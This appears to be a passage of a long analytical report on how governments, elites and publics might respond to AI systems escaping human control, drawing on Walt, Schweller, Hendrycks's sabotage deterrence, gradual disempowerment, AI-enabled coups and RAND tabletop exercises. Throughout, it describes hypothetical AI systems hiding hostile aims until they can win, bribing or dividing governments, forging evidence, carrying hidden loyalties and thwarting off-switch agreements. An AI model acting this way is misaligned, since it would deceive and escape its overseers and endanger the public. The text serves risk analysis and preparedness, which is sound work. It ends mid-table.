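Walt was writing about states, but his four criteria can also be applied to an AI system. A system that openly attacked hospitals and power grids would seem aggressive, and because it was already in every country's networks, it would be near to all of them. The theory predicts that governments would unite against it. A system that behaved well until it was ready to win, as Karnofsky expects, would seem much less threatening, and by the time it did seem threatening, it might already be certain to win. If states balance against whatever they fear most, a government that fears its rival more than the AI system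 may side with the system against the rival, and its leaders could sincerely describe this as self-defence.

In *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), Randall Schweller argues that Walt leaves out greed. He points out that Walt studied only states that already faced a serious outside threat, and so missed states that join the stronger side because they expect a reward. Joining the likely winner often requires little sacrifice, whereas balancing requires a lot. Schweller sorts states by how much they would sacrifice to defend what they have and how much they would sacrifice to gain more. The last column of the table applies his types to an AI system, which he does not do himself.

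| Type of state | What it wants | What Schweller expects it to do | What it might do about an AI system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lion | To keep what it has | Balance, or leave the fighting to others | Lead the containment, or wait for another great power to lead it |
| Lamb | To avoid paying much for anything | Appease, follow the trend, or keep its distance | Let the system stay and hope that it does no harm |
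| Jackal | Limited gains at little risk | Join the stronger side for a share of the spoils | Shelter the system in return for technology |
| Wolf | To overturn the existing order | Attack and accept great risks | Try to use the system against its rivals |

Governments content with the world as it is would thus have the most reason to resist, while those that resent it would be easier to win over with rewards. Schweller describes a 1940 meeting where the British ambassador, Stafford Cripps, urged Stalin to help restore the European balance of power against Germany. Stalin replied that the old balance had oppressed the Soviet Union as well as Germany, and that he would try to prevent its return. A government that resents American power might give a similar answer to an American appeal to defend humanity.

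An AI system that wanted to divide its opponents might not need any of them to fight on its side. Schweller argues that Hitler let Italy, the Soviet Union, Hungary and others take territory mainly to keep them out of an opposing coalition. By 1941 this had helped Germany dominate Europe. Hitler then attacked the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States, which created the only coalition that could beat him. In Schweller's view, the coalition that defeated Napoleon would likewise never have formed if he had not attacked his own allies and neutral states.

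These examples suggest that the victims of an aggressor may unite only after it has turned on them one by one. They are weak evidence of how often states bandwagon, because Schweller chose them to show that it happens rather than counting cases for and against. An AI system that kept its bargains for longer than Napoleon or Hitler did might never face a coalition like the ones that defeated them. But a human conqueror usually needs a population to govern and tax, while an AI system might need its human partners only until it could run its own power stations and factories. A government that understood this would have good reason to doubt that its reward for siding with the AI system would last.

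### A worked example of trust and attribution

This example, also with invented numbers, extends the assurance problem of the cross-border clean-up with an offer from the AI system and doubt about who is attacking. Two states can contain an AI system only if both resist. A state loses 2 by resisting, and each state loses 10 if containment fails. The AI system offers a benefit g to any state that does not resist.

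Let p be the chance that the rival also resists. A state that resists pays 2 for certain and loses 10 if the rival stays out, so it expects to lose 2 + 10(1 − p). A state that stays out loses 10 and collects g. Resisting is therefore the better choice if

p > (2 + g)/10

Without an offer, a state should resist if it thinks its rival is more than 20 per cent likely to do the same. An offer of 4 raises this threshold to 60 per cent, and with an offer of 8 or more the state has no reason to resist even if it is certain that its rival will. Each state also knows that its rival may have received an offer, which makes the rival less reliable. An AI system might therefore weaken an alliance without offering anything, by spreading a rumour that one member was negotiating.

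The alliance becomes more fragile as more states have to take part. Suppose containment needs ten states, and one of them is deciding whether to resist. If each of the other nine is 90 per cent likely to resist, independently of the rest, the chance that all nine do so is only about 39 per cent (0.9⁹). That is high enough for the state to resist if it has no offer, but not if it has an offer of 4.

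So far both states know that an AI system is responsible. Now let q be the chance that it is, and 1 − q the chance that the rival launched the attack and is blaming an AI system. A state that cooperates with its attacker, perhaps by opening its networks to the attacker's engineers, loses an extra 15. Cooperation then pays if

q(10p − 2 − g) > 15(1 − q)

Suppose the rival is 80 per cent likely to resist if an AI system really is to blame, and there is no offer. If the state is 90 per cent sure that an AI system is to blame, cooperation is worthwhile, because the expected gain is 5.4 and the expected loss is 1.5. If it is only 70 per cent sure, cooperation is not worthwhile, because the gain falls to 4.2 and the loss rises to 4.5. The table shows how sure the state would need to be for cooperation to be worthwhile in this and three other cases.

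| Chance that the rival resists (p) | Offer (g) | Cooperation pays if q is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 0.79 |

Joining a rival would not be worthwhile if there was more than about a 35 per cent chance that it had launched the attack itself, even if it was certain to help against an AI system. Confidence that a partner will help cannot make up for serious doubt about who is attacking. The exact thresholds mean little because they depend on invented figures for losses. Experimenters have tried simpler games of this kind on volunteers, and crisis exercises give a better idea of how sure officials would be about who launched the attack.

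### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that could stop a rival's dangerous AI project by itself might not need the rival's cooperation. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the great powers are already close to being able to stop one another's projects. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each knew that a nuclear attack would bring ruinous retaliation.

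Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has two reasons to fear a rival that is racing towards superintelligence. The rival might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and may be able to dominate everyone else. Either way, the state has a motive to disable the project. It could start with spying and covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres, and wider hostilities. A government that expects rivals to disable its project has less reason to start one. Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff could postpone superintelligence without a lengthy treaty negotiation, but they do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

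The proposal has an advantage over the alliance in the worked example because sabotage can succeed when only one state acts, while an alliance fails if one member stays out. Sabotage also relies on governments' existing fear of the rival rather than on trust.

Several objections follow from Fearon's model. To deter a rival, a state has to make clear what would trigger an attack and that it is willing to carry one out. But the rival has strong reasons to hide how far its project has advanced, and progress inside a data centre is harder to see than a missile silo. If AI systems began to do the research themselves, the state could have very little time to notice. A government that thought its rival was months from domination might also attack too early, on poor evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections and a shared understanding of the steps of escalation. These would help, but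 they require some of the cooperation that sabotage was supposed to make unnecessary.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect. A country that started a nuclear war could expect to lose its cities, but one that started a forbidden AI project might lose only the project. It could decide the attempt was worth the risk and try again in greater secrecy. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that hiding or burying a project would be slow and extremely expensive, and that the project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They also say that states could threaten things other than AI projects, which would make the punishment harsher but bring the dispute closer to an ordinary war.

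All this concerns deterrence before anyone has lost control. Once copies of an AI system have spread through several countries, disabling the data centre that produced it may achieve little. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people might be unable to regain control after the release of a single powerful system. The best time for sabotage would be the short period after a system had begun to act against its operators but before it had spread. At that point the government hosting it might not know anything was wrong, or might still hope to fix the problem quietly.

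Suppose China cut the power to an American data centre to stop an AI system running there. If American officials had already admitted that they could not shut the system down, they might accept the strike as help. If they thought the system was working normally, they would see the strike as an attack on American soil. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this danger, and want both sides to understand the possible steps well enough that neither could misread an act of sabotage. But they also recommend developing cyberattacks that leave few visible traces, partly because sabotage is hard to tell from an ordinary failed training run. If a state cannot tell whether it has been attacked, it cannot recognise the attack as limited or well meant.

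The threat of sabotage could also make it harder to respond to a real loss of control. If governments knew that their rivals regularly disabled AI projects, they would have more reason to blame a rival when a system failed. In the worked example, cooperation ended when a state's confidence that an AI system was to blame fell from 90 to 70 per cent.

A joint off-switch, which Hendrycks and colleagues mention only briefly, is the arrangement that best fits a loss of control. Two governments could agree in advance on the conditions for a shutdown and how each would carry it out. The host would then have consented before the crisis, and neither side would have to guess what a strike meant. But Goldstein's point about off-switches would still apply, because an AI system that understood the agreement would have a reason to prevent it or persuade one of the governments to leave it.

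### What the models leave out

All these models treat a state as one person with one set of interests. Fearon deliberately sets aside the problem that leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, though he thinks it matters a great deal in practice. It would matter at least as much in a deal with an AI system. In the worked example, if the offer g went to a president or a company instead of the country, a small bribe could be as effective as a very large one. Schweller discusses scholars who found that insecure rulers sometimes side with a hostile foreign power because it helps them against enemies at home.

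The models also treat the AI system as one party, and Karnofsky similarly assumes that AI systems would coordinate. If AI systems did not coordinate, they might compete for human support, and governments could try to divide them. Goldstein suggests making AI systems different enough from one another that they would struggle to act together.

Finally, the people in these models weigh their options calmly, and their beliefs about one another are inputs, like the fixed numbers p and q in the worked example. In a real crisis, the AI system might be able to change both numbers by forging evidence or by persuading each government that the other was about to give in. Officials would be frightened and short of time, and some would refuse to deal with such a system whatever it offered. The payoffs also leave out loyalty, which could keep an alliance together when the calculation favoured leaving it,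 and anger, which could make a government strike back at a rival that was trying to help.

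## Whether the powerful and the public would stay on the same side

If humans lost control of AI systems, a country's president, AI companies, soldiers and ordinary citizens might want different things. Until now, the powerful have needed ordinary people's work, taxes and military service, which gave them a practical reason to keep those people alive and reasonably content. Several writers argue that AI could remove this reason.

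### Why rulers have needed ordinary people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep economies and governments working in their interest. One is deliberate, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. The other is unplanned, and arises because economies and governments depend on people to function. Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on what they want. In the United States, about 60 per cent of economic output goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output. Kulveit and colleagues think the unplanned influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

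Governments that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police to turn up for work, so he cannot treat their families too badly. Officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, or stand aside while someone else overthrows the government.

During a loss of control, this freedom to refuse could help or hurt. Officials who would not help a would-be dictator might also refuse to carry out a shutdown. For example, an engineer might refuse, perhaps rightly, to cut the power to a district with two hospitals.

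In the past, new technology has changed how many people rulers need. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives the example of the ancient world, where bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot warriors could have the best weapons. Iron later made it possible to arm many foot soldiers, and power became less concentrated. Advanced AI might resemble bronze if only a few companies and governments could afford the data centres it requires.

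### How people could lose the means to resist

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could compete with people at almost everything. A company that had people check every decision would then be slower and more expensive to run than one that let AI systems decide. Current law would add to the incentive to switch, since employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for software. People who lost their jobs this way could no longer strike, and without money they could not organise much of a boycott.

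The result could still look like prosperity. Kulveit and colleagues describe "relative disempowerment", in which people become richer but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to afford food, land or energy because AI systems can use the same resources more profitably.

Kulveit and colleagues begin their argument about culture with the idea that beliefs and customs have always needed people to hold them and pass them on. A belief that ruined every community that held it would usually disappear with them. If AI systems could also preserve and spread beliefs, a very harmful one might survive without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI companions to become more common because they offer patience and affection that many people cannot easily find elsewhere. A government that wanted to shut down a dangerous system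 might therefore be asking some citizens to give up a friend or a therapist. Those citizens might also get most of their news about the danger from AI systems.

The state would collect more of its taxes from AI profits, replace some police and soldiers with machines, and rely on AI systems to draft and interpret laws. Surveillance could let it stop protests before they began. Elections might continue, but a government that lost one would have less to fear from ignoring the result.

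Taxing AI profits and sharing out the money is an obvious remedy, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for revenue. If humans lost control of the AI systems, shutting them down would also stop the profits and therefore the payments. People who were frightened of the systems might still oppose a shutdown, because they would have nothing else to live on.

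Managers and ministers who resist these changes would tend to lose out to those who do not. But *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, says they all assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That combination might not last, because companies that dismissed most of the workforce would lose many of their customers, and riots or a financial crash could halt the construction of data centres. Drago and Laine think the economy could continue without ordinary customers, because companies, governments and rich individuals would buy from one another. Neither side has direct evidence, since no country has replaced most of its workers.

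The public's leverage would therefore depend on when humans lost control of AI systems. If governments still needed human workers and soldiers, workers could strike and soldiers could refuse orders, so officials would have to take the public's wishes seriously. After decades of automation, the public might have no such leverage.

### Who would gain by delaying a shutdown

The "intelligence curse" in Drago and Laine's title is the loss of any financial reason to invest in ordinary people. They expect it to begin inside large companies. Suppose an AI system does a junior analyst's job faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the analyst costs. Most firms would stop hiring juniors before they dismissed anyone, and AI would then replace people further up through management. Once people's work no longer produced revenue, governments would have no economic reason to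 fund their education, even if parents still wanted human teachers.

Drago and Laine compare this future to rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or other resources. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Oil brings in about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

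If a government received 75 per cent of its revenue from companies that all ran on the same AI system, and that system began to act outside anyone's control, switching it off for a month would cost the government most of that month's income. The lost income would include the money for the soldiers and engineers who had to carry out the order. The owners of the companies might lose even more. If the early damage was a failing water supply in poor districts, the residents would have the most to gain from a quick shutdown, but neither the owners nor the government would need them.

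Owners would have a reason to delay if they expected to escape the harm themselves or were unsure how bad it would get.

Rentier states give the theory some support, but they also show that the incentive does not determine the outcome. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and from 1995 to 2014 both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Each had a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the oil money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

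Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share resource wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would protect people from a highly automated state. A ruler who had bought off his opponents could return to repression later, and with AI surveillance and armed drones he might not need to fear a revolt.

Norway is the more hopeful case. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and it has remained a strong democracy. But Norway already had honest courts, a capable civil service and a free press before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those already fairly democratic did not. If AI wealth works the same way, the state of a country's institutions before automation would matter most. The comparison is loose, though, because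 oil states still need people to run the ports and staff the army, and an automated state might not.

### An AI system that seems loyal

Leaders of a coup usually need soldiers to seize key buildings and officials to keep working the next morning. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider how a small group could take over a country without this help. They worry about three situations:

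- **AI systems loyal to a leader.** A president or general replaces human staff with AI systems that obey him personally, including when he gives orders that people would refuse.
- **Hidden loyalties.** Someone involved in building an AI system makes it secretly serve a particular person or group, while it appears to serve the army or ministry that uses it.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people have AI systems that are much better at strategy, hacking or weapons design than anything their opponents can use.

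All three let people gain power by keeping control of AI, but they could also cause or hide a loss of control. If hostile systems behave well until they can win, as Karnofsky expects, a leader cannot tell them from loyal ones by their obedience. If he first thought his system was 80 per cent likely to be loyal, he should still think so after it has obeyed a thousand orders. Meanwhile, he may have dismissed the officers who could have noticed something wrong or stopped it.

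One reader of *AI-enabled coups* made a similar point about the coup itself. Anyone who attempted it would have to trust AI systems to seize power and could not easily use people to control them. The attempt would therefore make it easier for the systems to take power for themselves. The reader added that if the systems handed power to the plotter, this would be evidence that they follow instructions, but the plotter would get that evidence only after attempting the coup.

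Hidden loyalties would also make it harder to tell who within a country was behind an AI system's actions. Suppose investigators found a military AI system copying secret files to an unknown server. It might be working for a minister, a foreign government or its own ends. The minister's rivals would have an obvious reason to blame him, even if he blamed the machine, as he would have obvious reason to do. These are predictions about what could go wrong with systems far more capable and trusted than those armies have used so far, and they include no estimate of how often it would happen.

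### Emergency powers

To contain an AI system that had spread through a country's networks, a government might need to seize data centres, cut communications and override the courts. It might also need to put a few trusted people in charge of its own most capable AI systems. These measures would give a small group much of what it needed to stay in power permanently. Even a leader who did not intend to do so would find that hard to prove.

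People who feared this group would have less reason to help it. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much their fear could matter. Containment has a 40 per cent chance of success without the public's help and an 80 per cent chance with it, and helping costs the public 2. A return to normal government afterwards is worth 10, permanent emergency rule is worth 2, and rule by the AI system is worth 0. If s is the chance that the leaders will give up their powers, successful containment is worth

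10s + 2(1 − s) = 2 + 8s

Public help raises the chance of success by 0.4, so it is worth giving if

0.4(2 + 8s) > 2

The public should therefore help if it thinks the leaders are more than 37.5 per cent likely to step down. Now suppose that people expect the AI system to treat them slightly better than permanent emergency rulers would, and value its rule at 3. Containment then takes something away from them as well, and the condition becomes

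0.4(2 + 8s − 3) > 2

The leaders would now have to be more than 75 per cent likely to step down. The example treats the public as one person, so it ignores each citizen's temptation to leave the work to others, which would make help even scarcer.

A leader's promise to step down would face the same commitment problem as a deal with an AI system. In earlier wars, leaders needed their citizens' help to win and to rebuild the country afterwards. Leaders who came out of this emergency with an automated army might not need anyone's consent. To make the promise believable, they would have to give others some power to enforce it, for example by sharing control of the emergency AI systems with courts, opposition parties and foreign inspectors. Sharing control would slow decisions, which could be dangerous while the hostile system was still running.

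International emergency powers could cause the same split on a larger scale. Even if only 1 per cent of the world's adults saw a global containment authority as a worse enemy than the AI system, that would be more than 50 million people. Most of them could do little to obstruct it, but a few might work in power stations or data centres. Governments could add to the distrust by hiding information because they expected the public to panic, a habit that disaster researchers call elite panic.

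Drago and Laine would rather avoid the choice. They want to make societies harder to attack before any emergency, partly because security threats lead to calls for centralised control. They would also give ordinary people AI of their own, so that no small group has a monopoly. This would make a coup harder, but it could make containment harder too. If millions of people owned AI systems and earned their living with them, a government would need many more people to cooperate in order to switch off a dangerous one.

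### Would human dictators be worse?

People's choice between these fears would depend on what they think each kind of ruler would do. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI system that takes over for itself. Davidson leans towards thinking the AI system would be less bad, but he calls the work a rough research note and expresses limited confidence in it.

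Davidson expects the average AI system to have better values than the average person. He argues that evolution and ordinary life often reward people for selfishness, whereas developers try to reward AI systems only for being helpful, honest and kind, and can watch them much more closely than anyone can watch a person. He also finds current systems more patient and less selfish than people.

But an AI system that seized power would probably have worse values than most AI systems, so the average is the wrong comparison. Suppose, with invented scores out of 100 for how good their values are, that half of all possible AI systems score 90 and half score 30, while half of all people score 60 and half score 40. The AI systems average 60 and the people average 50. But if only the worse half of each group would ever seize power, the choice is between an AI system at 30 and a person at 40. Davidson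 accepts that his greater uncertainty about AI values pushes in this direction.

He thinks the effect is weaker than it looks, because seizing power depends more on a willingness to break rules than on bad aims. An AI system might have learned fairly good values but not restraint. A human who took over the world would probably be unusually ruthless and might be vengeful or sadistic, traits he considers less likely in an AI system. He also expects an AI system clever enough to take over to avoid stupid and very harmful mistakes, though a human ruler could avoid them too by taking its advice. Against his conclusion, he notes that developers will probably train future systems more to complete tasks and less to be kind. Such systems might use the world's resources for things that have no value to people.

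Some readers of the forum version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disagreed. One objected that AI systems often learn something other than what their trainers intended, such as recognising rulers in medical images instead of tumours. An AI that took over would therefore have unpredictable goals, the reader argued, and many of these could lead to human extinction, which almost no competent human wants. Another reader replied that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler needed other people's cooperation, but a dictator who could replace everyone with machines might kill nearly all of them. The first reader answered that even a terrible dictatorship, unlike extinction, leaves some hope of a better future.

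A dictator might also want people around to love, admire or fear him. The second reader thought AI companions could satisfy such a ruler just as well. This part of the dispute is about human desires under conditions nobody has experienced, so neither reader could point to much evidence.

People's beliefs about this comparison would affect a crisis even if they were wrong. In the same discussion, one long-time believer in the dangers of AI wrote that they mutter "Claude for President", referring to Anthropic's AI system, when frustrated with government. They imagined an AI guardian with a fixed term, after which people could choose something else. Another commenter thought that extinction could be preferable to rule by a person willing to inflict severe suffering. A forum discussion cannot show how common such views are, but it does show that someone who takes the danger seriously may still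 find AI rule attractive. An AI system in conflict with an unpopular government would have every reason to offer it.

### Why elites might still side with the public

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from self-preservation applies to the rich as well as to presidents, and elites could lose their position even if humans lost control more slowly. In the most speculative part of Drago and Laine's account, company boards replace their chief executives with AI systems that do the job better. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Millidge's historical parallel of the English landed aristocracy, which owned most of the wealth before the industrial revolution but did not keep that position and lost power to entrepreneurs.

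Elites also compete with one another. If one company hid signs that its AI system was out of control, its rivals would gain by exposing it, and politicians out of office would gain by taking up the public's complaint. But competition also discourages a company or country from slowing down alone. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the countries whose citizens had the least influence would have the most powerful economies.

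Some of the people with the most to gain from AI, including executives at AI companies in 2026, have asked for limits on it. This is some evidence that not all elites want to race ahead. It is weaker evidence of what they would do in an emergency, when a shutdown would immediately cost them money and they might suspect their competitors of carrying on.

If AI made a country vastly richer, the AI's owners could also keep everyone comfortable with a small part of their wealth and avoid a dangerous conflict. Drago and Laine agree that abundance would soften the harm, but they would not rely on it, since rivalry between countries has grown even as the world has become richer than ever. Comfort would not restore the public's power to demand a shutdown. The decision would rest with the owners, who might recognise the danger to themselves only after replacing the people who could have carried out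 the order.

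## Crisis exercises and response plans

The worked example about trust treated each government's confidence that an AI system was to blame as a fixed number. Real officials would have to judge this quickly and from poor evidence. Tabletop exercises give some idea of how they might do it. A facilitator describes an imaginary crisis, the players argue about what to do, and the facilitator tells them what happens next.

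The exercise closest to a loss of control is Robot Insurgency, which RAND, an American research organisation, ran four times over two months from spring 2025. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each session lasted two hours and had two turns.

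In the first turn, a cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They do not communicate with anyone, and nobody knows their goals.

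Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials, including some former deputy secretaries, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied a lot between runs. All 11 players in the fourth run were officials, whereas the third had one official, two senior analysts and nine junior ones. The fourth run is therefore the best guide to what experienced officials would recommend, but Smith and colleagues mostly report how many groups raised a point, not which ones.

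### Pre-empting China or asking for its help

The players' preferred response in the first turn depended on who or what they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If the cause was an uncontrolled AI system, they thought the United States would need China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the system from spreading.

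The players thought that choosing one of these responses would rule out the others. The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it to cooperate closely against AI agents. All four groups therefore spent time discussing who was responsible, and players in each wanted the government to get better at attributing such attacks quickly.

Suppose the committee suspects China in the first week and sends warships towards Taiwan. In the second week it learns the truth and needs Chinese engineers to disconnect infected networks. By then China may have mobilised too, and its leaders might well suspect the new explanation is a trick. The opposite mistake, cooperating with the country behind the attack, could do just as much harm.

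The exercise made this easier than it might be in reality. The facilitator gave the players no information about the culprit in the first turn and settled the question in the second. The players therefore never had to decide whether to work with China when they were, say, 70 per cent sure that an AI system was responsible. In the worked example, that level of confidence was too low for cooperation to be worthwhile.

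Two other worries pushed the players towards confrontation. They said uncertainty about further attacks would make them favour more aggressive and preventive action, even if it was disruptive. They also feared that China or another state would take advantage of the United States while it was busy, and they wanted ways to deter this. Both reactions are understandable, but a rival also under attack could easily mistake them for preparations for war.

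The players did identify some measures that they would want whoever was responsible, which Smith and colleagues call no-regret responses:

- strengthening cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military command and communications
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- preparing plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

The United States could take most of these measures at home without anyone's agreement. They would give investigators some time for attribution, but the agents would keep spreading abroad in the meantime.

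Once the players knew that AI agents were responsible, all four groups said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing set up before any crisis, so that both governments would be used to discussing the danger (they took up a similar idea in their 2026 talks). Players in one group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. In that case, even a government that wanted to cooperate might not be able to tell whether a message from its rival was genuine.

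This agreement among the four groups is encouraging, but it shows only what players in American roles thought the United States should do. Nobody played China, so no player could refuse on its behalf, ask for something in return, or accuse the Americans of having built the agents. In every group, at least some players wanted to develop AI for cyberdefence quickly during the crisis. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably ask why the United States was building more powerful AI while asking China to shut its systems down.

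People can also know that AI agents carried out an attack and still think about it in terms of the rivalry with China. *Red Kraken*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, discussed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face alongside a speech that Chinese leader Xi Jinping gave a day after OpenAI's disclosure. The analysis described both as signs of a new age of cyber strategy, although an American company's models had carried out the attack.

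### Switching off the machines

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the United States could do it on a large scale. The players did not know which systems were most at risk. For infrastructure, they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, but it was not detailed enough for them to decide what to unplug. They also wanted estimates of how much their emergency measures would harm the economy and society.

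A shutdown would need help from the companies that make and run the machines. Many robots in the United States may be imports, so some of these companies would be abroad. Even a domestic shutdown might depend on foreign cooperation.

Some players suggested building physical off-switches into machines, since an attacker might control the software. Two groups discussed how such switches would affect security and civil rights. A government that could turn off every connected vehicle would be better prepared for rogue AI agents, but a leader could also use that power to stop protesters from reaching the capital.

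In the second turn, all four groups wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Many players thought existing capabilities would not be enough and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far.

People who believe this might try to negotiate with the agents, but the exercise did not test whether they would, because the agents were silent and could not offer anyone a deal. The players did say they needed to understand the agents' motives better in order to communicate with them. In a future version, the agents could offer to leave American hospitals and power stations alone if the United States stayed out of the fight. Having them make the same offer privately to a second group playing China would be especially informative.

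Two of the groups discussed how the public would respond. At first they mainly wanted to prevent panic from interfering with their plans. In the second turn, some players thought the threat could justify a form of civil defence in which citizens destroyed dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes might wreck systems the government needed to end the crisis. The players did not resolve this, but they agreed that the government would need to communicate well in either case.

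Even the players who wanted citizens' help assumed that the government would decide what citizens should do. Nobody played the public or an AI company, so the exercise provides little evidence about whether people would obey, or whether a company would switch off a profitable system when the committee asked.

Robot Insurgency belongs to a larger series that ran nine scenarios a total of 52 times in its first year, for more than 1,400 player-hours. Rich Girven, who described the series for RAND, wrote that its goal was "not prediction but preparedness", which is a sensible way to read the results. A two-hour exercise is long enough for players to discover that nobody has a list of systems to unplug, but it probably can't show how a committee would behave after a week with little sleep, when its members' own families had lost power and a mistake could start a war.

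### How other exercises compare

Another scenario in the series, Two Moonshots, begins before any loss of control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how players first learn that China will spend $200 billion trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at every intellectual task) within 12 months. A leading American company then claims to have built AGI already and asks the US government for support.

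Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to hinder its progress or speed up America's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage also wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures.

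In both scenarios, players' attitudes to China depended on what they believed about the threat. In Robot Insurgency, the facilitator eventually told everyone what to believe, whereas the players in Two Moonshots had to judge claims about technology for themselves and did not all agree. A real loss of control might be more like Two Moonshots in this respect, because the company responsible might claim that it could still fix the problem, and officials would have to decide whether to believe it.

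Rivalry can continue through a worldwide disaster in these scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise run ten times with 119 participants. In it, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create, causing a pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The race is part of the script, so it is not evidence that states would behave this way. But it is plausible for the same reason that a warning event might make a defence ministry want more AI.

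*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which European officials faced a different problem. They played cabinet members whose government had publicly backed and funded the maker of FlowGPT, an AI model that criminals were using for large numbers of cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable model with few safeguards became available for anyone to download, so the government could no longer reduce the danger by pressuring one company.

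Acting against FlowGPT's maker would have meant admitting a failure and damaging a company the government regarded as a national asset. The officials also had to rely on the company's account of how dangerous the model was. A government that would hesitate under these conditions to restrict a model criminals were misusing might also hesitate to shut down one acting on its own.

The officials debated whether to share information about the threat only with a few trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. They concluded that they needed international cooperation, but that negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. This is stronger evidence than a general statement in favour of cooperation, because the officials ran into the difficulty while trying to respond. However, they did not have to negotiate with a real foreign government.

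Few published exercises had anyone play the rival. In one that did, at a Washington symposium in April 2025, some participants played China. The participants dealt with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, along with signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) does not report whether the Chinese and American sides cooperated, but it quotes one participant, Peter Huang, as saying that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events.

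The AI Futures Project also has players represent rival governments, as well as AI companies and the AI systems themselves. Its members held roughly 25 tabletop exercises while developing *AI 2027*. A player in two of its games described very different results. In one, an American leadership that was unusually competent and worried about AI led an agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the other, China had the competent and worried leadership, the other players acted roughly as they would expect their real counterparts to, and the AI systems won easily.

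The player attributed this to China having much less bargaining power. If talks failed, the United States could carry on and probably win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover. China would therefore accept almost any American deal that gave it a share of the future. When China asked for a pause, it had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and unwilling to stop. One of the game's organisers thought that China could have bargained more aggressively. But the story began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time.

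Two games with different assigned beliefs cannot show how likely cooperation is, but they suggest that it may depend heavily on which government becomes worried first. If the weaker government sees the danger and the stronger one does not, their shared interest in survival may not lead to an agreement.

The AI systems in the second game also gained a lot of influence by advising nearly everyone who mattered and exploiting conflicts between people. This resembles the separate deals in the bargaining model, although the player was unsure whether real systems would be so persuasive. Copies of the AI systems with different instructions also frequently came into conflict with each other.

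In Intelligence Rising, another game with competing teams, governments and technology companies race to build advanced AI. Its designers want to explore possible futures and make players more aware of catastrophic risks. Players who learn that racing can end badly may be learning something true about AI, but the designers also hoped to teach them that.

The table shows how far the main exercises can speak to relations between rivals.

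| Exercise | Number of runs | Players | Roles they took |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
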